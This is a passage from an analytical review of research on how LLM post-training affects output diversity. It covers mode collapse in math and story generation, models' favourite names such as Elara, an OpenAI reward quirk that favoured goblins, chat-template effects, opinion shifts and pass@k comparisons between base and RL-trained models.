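Without reasoning, the model regained most of the lost distance on Reddit posts, but its summaries got much worse. The rate at which GPT-4.1 mini chose the Think model's summaries over the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail and from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts. Much of the added variety may therefore be variation among poor summaries.

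The test also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, because it was trained to reason before answering. The researchers removed all reasoning before measuring diversity, so their results don't show whether the reasoning varied. Two responses could reach the same short answer through different reasoning and still count as nearly identical.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, and losing that variety is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the distance among all 16 responses, and then among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. They counted a loss of diversity as real narrowing if it remained among the correct responses.

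On GSM8K, the distance among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. About 65% of the loss therefore remains when incorrect responses are excluded.

The researchers' stated shares don't always match the distances they report. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for their results on the final Instruct model.

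| Task | Real narrowing, as stated | Real narrowing, from the distances |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% | 91% |
| Math (three tasks) | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (basic programming problems) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | 10% |

The large discrepancy is on MBPP, where the figure for the final Think model is similar, at 65%. Since 38% and 62% add up to 100%, the paper may have swapped the share due to removed errors with the share due to narrowing. Another of its measures supports the higher figure. The average syntax-tree difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

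On either set of figures, removing errors explains most of the diversity loss on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval. But the HumanEval result is fragile because, by the paper's pass@16 figure, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. At most about 23 problems could therefore count toward its score for correct programs, which requires at least two correct programs per problem. These were probably the easier problems, while the tuned models' scores covered nearly the whole set.

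This selection also affects the other tasks, though less severely. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models solved several times, as Lee and colleagues did when they counted approaches to math problems. Embedding distance can't reliably distinguish a different method from different phrasing, so "real narrowing" here doesn't always mean a model has lost a method.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the narrowing makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

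They also compared two models with the same accuracy on algebra, about 49%. Voting added about 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think without reasoning, and the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as far apart as Think's. The researchers attribute the larger gain to this variety, but it can't be the direct cause because voting counts only final answers, and all the correct ones agree. Variety among the errors is a more likely explanation, since the correct answer wins more often when the wrong answers are scattered.

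### How uniform are deployed models?

The Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 comparisons used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, but studies of widely used chatbots also find very similar answers. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes research by Liwei Jiang's team, who call the pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". The team asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. The 1,250 responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Across the study's other prompts, a model's repeated responses were barely distinguishable from one another in nearly four out of five cases.

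Models from different companies also gave similar responses. Responses from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 81%, and the two models' product descriptions for iPhone cases shared whole phrases. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including shared data sources, training on text from other models and similar alignment methods, but they did not test which was responsible.

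University of Copenhagen researchers compared the variety of factual claims in chatbot answers with that in Google's results (*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge*, 2026). They tested 27 models on 155 topics, with 200 phrasings of the request for each topic, based on real users' questions. They extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. GPT-5 gave the most varied information, but its answers were at least 18.7% less varied than Google's results. Because the prompts differed, this result measures variety across requests, not across repeated answers to one prompt.

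Neither study isolates the effect of post-training. That would require comparing each chatbot with its own base model, which outside researchers can't do for closed models such as GPT-5. A search engine is a poor substitute for the base model because it returns pages by many authors. Some of the gap could also come from pre-training, since Wu and Farnia found that even base models produced less variety than their training data.

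## Do a post-trained model's favourite outputs come from the base model?

If post-training only amplified the base model's preferences, a post-trained model's most common outputs should already be the most common outputs of its base model. A mismatch would show that something in post-training, not the base model, determined which outputs became most common. Post-training could still be only reweighting, because a large enough reward can make a one-in-a-billion output common.

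### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected stories from four chat models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. They sent each model five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories in total. Another language model extracted the characters' names, settings and occupations. They then took the words that at least two of the four models used and selected a core of 11, using a statistical test for sharp drops in how many stories each word appears in.

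At least one of the 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The others are Mara, Elara, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor.

The abstract describes little difference between models, which is true of the lighthouse but not of the names. Most uses of "Elias" came from Gemini, most uses of "Mara" from GPT and most uses of "Elara" from Olmo. Claude hardly used any of the three names, but it used "lighthouse" more than any other model.

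Published fiction doesn't explain these choices. In 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021, "Elias" is about 900 times rarer than in the generated stories. Olmo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could also search that, using a classifier to separate fiction from other text. Here are some of their counts, in uses per million words:

| Word | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo's own stories |
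|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The three names fit an origin in post-training quite well. Their order of frequency in Olmo's output matches their order in the fiction in its post-training data and reverses their order in the pre-training fiction, though three names would match a given order by chance one time in six. The lighthouse fits much less well, because compared with the pre-training fiction, the post-training fiction mentions lighthouses only about twice as often and uses "keeper" less often.

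Frequency alone can't be the explanation, because only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (3.9%) contain any core word. The share rises from 3.0% of the stories for SFT to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. Many of the remaining stories are fan fiction or have adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual material, which would favour harmless stories about lighthouse keepers, but they leave this for others to test.

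### How strong is the causal claim?

The biggest gap is that Hamilton and Mimno did not sample the base model. A word's frequency in a corpus is an average over all kinds of fiction, but a model's output depends on the prompt. Web pages where a bare request for a story is immediately followed by the story may be mostly posted chatbot conversations. If so, the Olmo base model might already use the name Elara when given such a request. The base model is public, so anyone could check this.

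For DPO, they also counted only the accepted responses, but DPO responds to differences within a pair. If 8% of accepted stories and 2% of rejected ones contain a core word, training will tend to promote it, but if both shares are 8%, the pairs may have no effect on it. The most direct test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, repeat the post-training and see whether Elara disappears.

The case is weaker still for Claude, Gemini and GPT, whose training data is secret. Hamilton and Mimno consider it likely that all current models used similar preference data, but they infer this from the similar outputs. Some of these names may also be in Olmo's data because chatbots already overused them, since about three quarters of its post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and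 López Valverde, 2026) calls the Olmo tracing an end-to-end attribution to source documents, but the evidence supports only a plausible source for one model's names.

Their own experiments suggest that which name a model favours and how strongly it favours it have separate causes. In stories from 20 models in four languages, two randomly chosen characters from the same model shared a first name 7.3% of the time, as if each model were choosing evenly among about 14 names. When the prompt banned the known favourites, the models overused other names instead. A few thousand stories might therefore explain why the favourite is Elara, but not why the model favours one name so strongly.

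Favourite names also change between releases. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine Claude models to invent an expert, with 30 prompts per model. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses but only 6% of Sonnet 4.6's. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to active suppression by the developer, but this is a guess, since they had access only to the models' outputs. If the two releases share a base model, the change must come from post-training, but outsiders don't know whether they do.

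### Rare words that post-training makes common

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares Llama 3.2-3B Base with its tuned version, Instruct. Both models were given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to continue. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in Base's text to 125 in Instruct's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. The size of the second increase is unreliable, because 0.6 per million in a sample of this size is only one or two uses. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base, and all but one of them were also more frequent in its text than in the real second halves. Because these words were rare in both the base model's text and the human text, Instruct is not exaggerating a habit of the base model.

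To see whether human feedback could be responsible, Juzek and Ward showed people 30 pairs of similar abstracts, each with one abstract that used more of these words. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. That preference is slight, but at DPO's optimum it would multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 2.6 at β = 0.1, and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01. The experiment doesn't show that feedback was the cause, because Instruct also went through SFT, whose examples could have contained the same words.

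A developer can inspect its own rewards, as OpenAI did in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality, available at the time, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were nearly 80 times as frequent with the personality as without it. OpenAI found that the reward used to train this personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

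The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A habit can therefore begin as a rare output that one model samples by chance and reach the next model through training data.

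### When reinforcement learning has nothing to import

To separate these influences, researchers need to know everything the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pre-trained their own models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and three sets of solved problems. The solutions in each set have a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K problems with RLVR, mostly using the PPO algorithm, without adding new example solutions.

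A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within one pass over the problems. Its first-attempt accuracy rose most during the switch, but its accuracy within 64 attempts fell slightly by the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong (0.01 instead of 0.001), the model still wrote some solutions in ordinary language. Its first-attempt accuracy was about the same, and its accuracy within 64 attempts did not decline.

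The winning format was not always the most common one at the start. In one model, 62% of the initial solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM won. The policy-gradient formula, pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward), shows how this is possible. Suppose the common format is right 10% of the time, the less common one 40% and everything else never. The average reward is then 0.174, and the formula gives 0.62 × (0.10 − 0.174) = −0.046 for the common format and 0.28 × (0.40 − 0.174) = +0.063 for the less common one, so the common format becomes less likely from the first step.

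The optimum under a weak KL penalty would be less extreme, because these two formats would keep their original shares of the correct answers, about 36% and 64%. The near-total switch Zhao and colleagues observed must therefore come largely from the path of training, as in the simple models of collapse without a penalty.

The most accurate format doesn't always come to dominate, either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, the initial shares stayed similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but the model came to favour OpenMathInstruct1 and its final accuracy was lower. The researchers treat this as a failure case, since the most accurate format dominated in most of their runs.

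Model size also changed the result. With all three formats in the data, the 1-billion-parameter model switched to ordinary language, even though this was its least common format at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to learn to solve problems in ordinary language, while a small one depends on simple code. If so, the format a model ends up favouring depends on how far each format can improve during training, which can't be determined from a sample of the base model's outputs.

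These are small models that solve school arithmetic, and a format is a much broader category than a name. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can overturn the base model's ranking even when every option was in the pre-training data.

### How much of the narrowing comes from the chat template?

Chat models normally receive a request inside a template that adds special markers and labels for the user's and assistant's turns. Base models usually receive plain text. Comparing the two may therefore mean changing the prompt as well as the model.

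Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, kept the model fixed and varied only whether the prompt used a template. When they asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the plain instruction produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while nearly all the headlines produced with the template were about science. Across five instruction-tuned models and nine tasks, the plain instruction gave more varied outputs in 41 of 45 comparisons. Removing the template doubled the mean embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's completions of the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38.

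Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones restored little of the variety. Even with plain-text labels for the two speakers, responses were much less varied than with the bare instruction. Yun and colleagues conclude that models learn to associate the dialogue structure with a narrow range of responses.

Dropping the template may also partly switch off the post-training. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model with the template and tested it both ways:

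| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 26% | 39% | 24% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 18% | 31% | 16% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9% | 3% | 9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26% | 16% | 30% |

Without the template, each score moved back towards the base model's, whether that made it better or worse. The extra variety may come from the base model's original behaviour. Yun and colleagues did not measure the base model's diversity, which would have tested this.

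They also fine-tuned a model on the same data without any template. Its answers to factual questions were much more varied than the template-trained model's, but its short-story completions were only slightly more varied (0.40 versus 0.36 on one dataset). Fine-tuning on these examples may therefore make stories less varied even without the template.

A fair comparison would test the chat model both with its template and with a plain prompt, and give the base model the same plain prompt. The test with the template shows what users get, while the plain prompt is better for finding out which of the base model's preferences remain in the weights.

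### Whose opinions does the tuned model give?

Opinions were an early case in which post-training appeared to replace the base model's preferences. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using a score that equals 1 when the two distributions are identical.

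The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. These groups resemble the annotators OpenAI described in an earlier paper, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company knows who supplied the feedback for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-tuned model still resembled the base models, so feedback tuning doesn't always cause this shift.

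OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 moved "towards" liberals only in the sense that it moved away from them less than from conservatives. It matched both groups less well than the base model davinci did, with the score falling from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.773 to 0.683 for conservatives. The tuned model typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and no large group of people is that unanimous.

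Sharpening alone can produce such a shift. Suppose a base model answers "approve" 51% of the time, while 90% of liberals and 20% of conservatives approve. The model is closer to the conservatives, at 31 points away, than to the liberals, at 39. If training raises "approve" to 99%, the model is 9 points from the liberals and 79 from the conservatives, so its closest group has changed even though its favourite answer is still "approve". To find out whether feedback brought in new opinions, we would need to compare a tuned model's top answer to each question with that of its own base model. Santurkar and colleagues grouped the models by type and did not establish that text-davinci-003 was trained from davinci.

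Training certainly can change the favourite answer, as the experiments by Dierking and colleagues on cultural questions showed.

### Amplifying, promoting and importing

A post-trained model's favourite output can relate to the base model in three ways. The first is amplification, where the favourite was already the base model's most common output under the same prompt. This happened in the failure case in *Echo Chamber*, where the format that came to dominate had been the most common from the start.

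Post-training promotes an output when the model initially sampled it less often than the alternatives and the reward then made it more common than them. TinyGSM's rise from 28% is a clear but mild example. The goblins are probably a stronger one, because OpenAI identified a reward that favoured them, although it published no figures for the base model.

Post-training imports a preference when the training examples supply the output, so the model never has to sample it first. Olmo's character names are the best candidate for this, and the goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data may be another. Import differs from promotion in where the training signal comes from, not in whether the model could already produce the output. A developer would therefore have to change the reward to stop promotion, but change the examples to stop import.

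## Can each model still produce what the other produces?

The outputs a model produces most often are only a small part of what it can produce. To compare the full ranges, we have to check whether the base model can already give the post-trained model's answers, and whether the post-trained model can still give answers that it no longer gives by default.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

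*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The evidence was a Llama model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated this model's responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, according to an expert's answer printed in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper about a system that summarises research. A thousand examples probably can't teach a model much about the world, but a comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show what the base model could already write.

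Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, leaves a base model's weights unchanged. It gives the model instructions and three sample questions with human-written answers, and the model then answers new questions in the same manner. They also found that base and chat models usually rank the same next token highest and differ mainly on stylistic words. This agreement is only limited evidence that the base model could produce the chat model's answers on its own, because at each step it receives the text that the chat model has written so far. If a long answer contains 20 tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.1 each, its probability of producing the whole answer is at most 10⁻²⁰.

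### One long answer or several short ones

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contested questions and 50 broad ones, such as requests for advice. GPT-4 graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. "Overlap" in this table is the share of word stems that two answers to the same question have in common, averaged over pairs from five samples.

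| Model | Helpfulness, contested | Overlap, contested | Helpfulness, broad | Overlap, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 4.94 | 0.34 |

On both sets of questions, the URIAL prompt closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness.

The chat model's answers are more alike but much longer, about eleven times as long on the contested questions. Lake and colleagues argue that the chat model combines the useful points that the base model spreads over several answers into one. When a base model's answer contained information that the chat model's answer lacked, GPT-4 usually graded it as unhelpful. On the contested questions, most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model consistently tended to present both. The researchers call this a shift from "distributional" pluralism, where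 different samples express different views, to "Overton" pluralism, where a single response covers the range of reasonable views.

This is a fair account of what a reader learns from one answer, but it doesn't show that the chat model has kept the base model's range. A user who wants an argument for one side won't find it in five balanced surveys, and the surveys don't show how common each view is. GPT-4 also judged which missing information was unhelpful, and as a post-trained model it may undervalue one-sided answers.

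Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the chat model. Their strongest prompt included the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of its answer to the current one. They drew five samples from the base model and kept the one closest to the chat model's answer. Its overlap with that answer averaged 0.33 on the broad questions and 0.31 on the contested ones, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 between two of the chat model's own answers. They conclude that the base model's distribution already covers the chat model's answers.

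The comparison favors the base model because it compares the best of five samples with an average pair. The summary also supplies much of the content, so this result mainly shows that the base model can expand an outline in the chat model's style. The prompts without a summary are better evidence of whether the base model can produce what the chat model does. They also brought the base model closer to the chat model, though not as close as the prompts with a summary did. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the questions excluded programming, so the study provides little evidence about the abilities that RLVR trains.

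### How much does post-training have to add?

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds to the base model only the part of post-training that it counts as superficial. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the result still fell short of the fully post-trained model on school arithmetic and TruthfulQA. The paper concludes that post-training also involves deeper knowledge. This is a reasonable objection to the strongest form of the hypothesis, but lower accuracy doesn't prove that the base model can't reach the right answers. For example, the Olmo 3 base model solved nearly all the GSM8K problems when given sixteen attempts at each.

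Part of the dispute comes from the wording of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters offer three apparently unrelated kinds of evidence: that a base model can perform well after training on a few examples, after changes to a few parameters, or with a good prompt. It adds that the hypothesis was easy to attack because nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". The paper bases its own definition on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. For a language model, the question becomes how much added information the base model needs to perform a task well.

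However, a small amount of information can greatly change a model's outputs. Singling out a one-in-a-billion output takes about 30 bits, and two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 31. Post-training could therefore be superficial in this sense and still produce expansion at a realistic number of samples.

### Why annotators may favour typical answers

It is easier to show that a post-trained model can still produce the base model's outputs than to show that it can't. If a new prompt brings back a missing output, training had only suppressed it, but if the prompt fails, another one might have worked. For example, switching off the reasoning in Olmo 3 Think restored little variety on most tasks, but other methods might restore more.

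Zhang and colleagues offer both an explanation for the suppression and a prompt that partly reverses it. Their explanation is "typicality bias", a tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text. They model the reward for response y as its true quality plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

R(y) = quality(y) + α log p₀(y)

Substituting this into the optimum for reward maximisation with a KL penalty gives:

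p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ exp(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

With the bias, training raises the original odds between two equally good answers to the power γ, whereas without it the odds would stay the same. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6, and a 60:40 split becomes 92:8. If β is 0.01, the same split becomes about a billion to one. A slight preference for typical text can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that is just as good as the more likely one.

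To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Responses that were more likely under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its strength in training, because they use the likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity or completeness, which might affect both their likelihood and their ratings.

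Typicality bias by itself can only exaggerate the base model's preferences among equally good answers. It may explain why one common joke displaces the others, but not why Llama's tuned version uses "underscore" so often, since that word was rare in the base model's text.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, relies on a collapsed model giving its most likely response to each prompt. When the prompt is "Tell me a joke about coffee", that response is one particular joke, but when the prompt requests five jokes with their probabilities, it is a set of different jokes. The researchers argue that this set approximates the distribution the model learned in pre-training. They usually ask for about five responses at a time and repeat the request, because quality falls when a single list gets too long. A user can also ask for responses below a certain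 probability to get more unusual ones.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to benefit more. These results are good evidence that post-training had suppressed much of the missing variety without removing it. The remaining third may be gone, or a better prompt may recover it.

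It is less clear that the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared Verbalized Sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using questions with many valid ones. These are the percentages of valid answers that each model covered when it could list up to 100:

| Instruction | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's prompt, plain list | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| In the user's prompt, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
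| In the system prompt, plain list | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| In the system prompt, with probabilities (original wording) | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Asking for a plain list in the user's prompt did better than the original version of Verbalized Sampling for both models. Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but where the instruction was placed usually made a bigger difference. Most of the benefit on such questions therefore seems to come from asking for a list. The test doesn't cover jokes or stories, where the set of valid answers has no clear limit.

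The stated probabilities are also text that the model writes, so they need not match how often it would give each answer when sampled repeatedly. In the paper's illustration, a model asked for a US state assigns Alaska a probability of 17%.

### Higher temperatures and older checkpoints

Raising the sampling temperature makes a collapsed model's valid alternatives more likely, but it does the same for invalid tokens. Suppose a model assigns 98% probability to its most likely token, 1% to one valid alternative, and the last 1% evenly across 1,000 invalid tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, the alternative rises to 3%, but the invalid tokens rise to 31% in total. Applying a top-p cutoff of 0.95 before raising the temperature would remove the invalid tokens, but it would also remove the alternative.

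Dang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in whole solutions to math problems. They point out that pass@k depends on how evenly a model's success is spread across problems, as well as on its average success. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one and never the other, both average 50% on a single attempt, but with four attempts the first scores 94% and the second still scores 50%.

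In Gemma-2-2B, longer SFT lowered the average error but made success less even across problems. Higher temperatures made success more even again but increased errors. Averaging the early and final weights improved both error and evenness, so it raised first-attempt accuracy and restored success over many attempts. When a reward model or a majority vote chose among many samples, the averaged model led by 5 to 7% on a set of competition problems. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either the early or the final checkpoint.

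This result shows that a developer who has kept an old checkpoint can reverse much of the loss. It doesn't show that the final model still contained the missing solutions, because half of the average comes from the old checkpoint, which had not yet lost them. If a prompt brings the solutions back, that is stronger evidence that they were only suppressed, because prompting doesn't change the weights.

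### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues also used their questions about cultural differences to test whether training a model to favour one view makes it worse at expressing another. One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions, each with two opposing sides, so the researchers trained twelve copies of each model, one for each side. They tested the copies on about 1,500 questions not used in training.

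They measured three things. The default is the answer the model picks when the prompt favours neither side. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model takes whichever side it is explicitly told to take. Recognition is the share on which it picks the answer that matches whichever side is described. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
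|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After SFT, the model chose the trained side even when the instructions told it to choose the other. The researchers infer that it usually couldn't tell which answer matched the request, rather than refusing to follow it, because it also failed at recognition on most of the questions where steering failed.

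The scoring makes that inference uncertain. A question counts only if the model is right about both sides, so random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always picked the trained answer would score zero. A recognition score of 11% suggests that the model mostly repeated its trained choice even when the task was only to find a match. It may have been able to distinguish the sides but defaulted to the trained answer anyway.

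The models' free-form answers support this reading. When the models were told to argue for the untrained side, another language model rated how fully their answers agreed with it, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is complete agreement. Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after training, which is still above neutral, so the trained models could usually argue for the side that they almost never chose in the multiple-choice test. If being able to produce an answer when prompted is the standard, much of the multiple-choice loss was therefore suppression.

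DPO and RLHF also reduced steerability on multiple-choice questions. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A weaker penalty (lower β) didn't always reduce steerability more. With RLHF, Llama's final free-text steerability was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001, and the drop in steerability depended more on how long training lasted than on β. The multiple-choice results for RLHF are less reliable because the trained models often gave most of their probability to something other than the two answer letters.

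RLHF made Llama usually pick one side even when the preference labels were mixed. When the labels favoured one side on 75% of the training questions, RLHF at β = 0.001 made Llama pick that side by default on 93% of the test questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55–45 split, Llama still picked the majority side by default on 70% of them. The reward model trained on the 75–25 labels favoured the majority side on nearly every question, instead of reproducing the split.

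### What recovery after retraining proves

To test whether the loss was reversible, the researchers trained the collapsed Llama models further on recognition questions alone. None of these questions included an instruction to take a side, yet steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%. Steerability in free text rose to 6.63, slightly above the original model's 6.28. The models mostly kept their trained defaults, although one of the twelve then picked its trained side on only 35% of questions. Some models began to write malformed answers, and in the worst case only 21% were valid.

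A steerable model with a strong default is useful, but recovering steerability through training is weaker evidence that it was suppressed than recovering it with a prompt would be, because training can also teach new skills. Both scores in the table ended above their starting values, so the extra training must have added something. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, which may have helped the skill transfer, and each condition was trained only once.

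Dierking and colleagues repeated the procedure in a smaller experiment with US survey questions on politics, using the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the two sides. Llama's recognition score was only 13% before either round of training. It rose to 33% during the one-sided training, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%, so the two don't always decline together. After recognition training, recognition was 64% and steerability was 66%. The training can't have only restored an old ability, because the original model scored lower on both measures.

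If a collapsed model needed far fewer recognition examples than a model that had never had the skill, some of the skill probably survived in its weights. The experiment has no such control, but it does show that brief training can make the other side accessible again, which may be all a developer needs to know.

### Setting a target for the mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the default from collapsing, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target distribution over viewpoints, such as an even split. Training then maximises the usual reward with its KL penalty, minus a second penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the target. At the optimum, the share of each viewpoint s is:

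share(s) ∝ (share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) × (target share)^a, where a = λ/(β + λ)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would give two views probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the target is an even split. The shares become 91% and 9% if λ equals β, and 61% and 39% if λ is nine times β. Within each view, responses keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF, so the method rebalances the views without adding variety to how the model expresses either one.

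In practice, a language model rates sampled answers on the seven-point scale, and training rewards positions that appear less often than the target specifies. Two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each rewarded one side of one cultural dimension while setting a target for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The rewarded side also became the default on its dimension. Both runs used β = 0.01 and λ = 1, which gives a ≈ 0.99, so the ideal solution would normally be much closer to the target than either model got.

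Part of the difference may come from a change in the objective. The formula applies to each prompt separately, but training pools the ratings across all relevant prompts, because estimating a distribution for each one would take many samples. A model could therefore meet a target of an even split by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. That would restore variety across prompts, but a user who repeated a question would get the same view every time. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method also preserves steerability.

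## Does reinforcement learning let a model solve problems its base model could not?

Problems with checkable answers give the clearest test of whether training expands what a model can solve, because success is well defined and repeated sampling can estimate its probability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also adds no example solutions, so if an RLVR-trained model regularly solves a problem that its starting model practically never solves, it can't have copied the solution from new training text.

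Lucky guesses complicate the test more as the number of attempts grows. Every answer on the AIME, an American math competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would hit the right answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64%. Luck is a smaller problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

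Much of the debate responds to a 2025 paper by Yue, Chen and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For math, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with versions of the same models that other groups had trained with RLVR. They also tested models for programming and for math problems with images. Most of these models had been through other post-training before RLVR. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, without worked examples.

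With one attempt per problem, the RLVR-trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level math and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Some trained models began almost 30 points ahead and still fell behind. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

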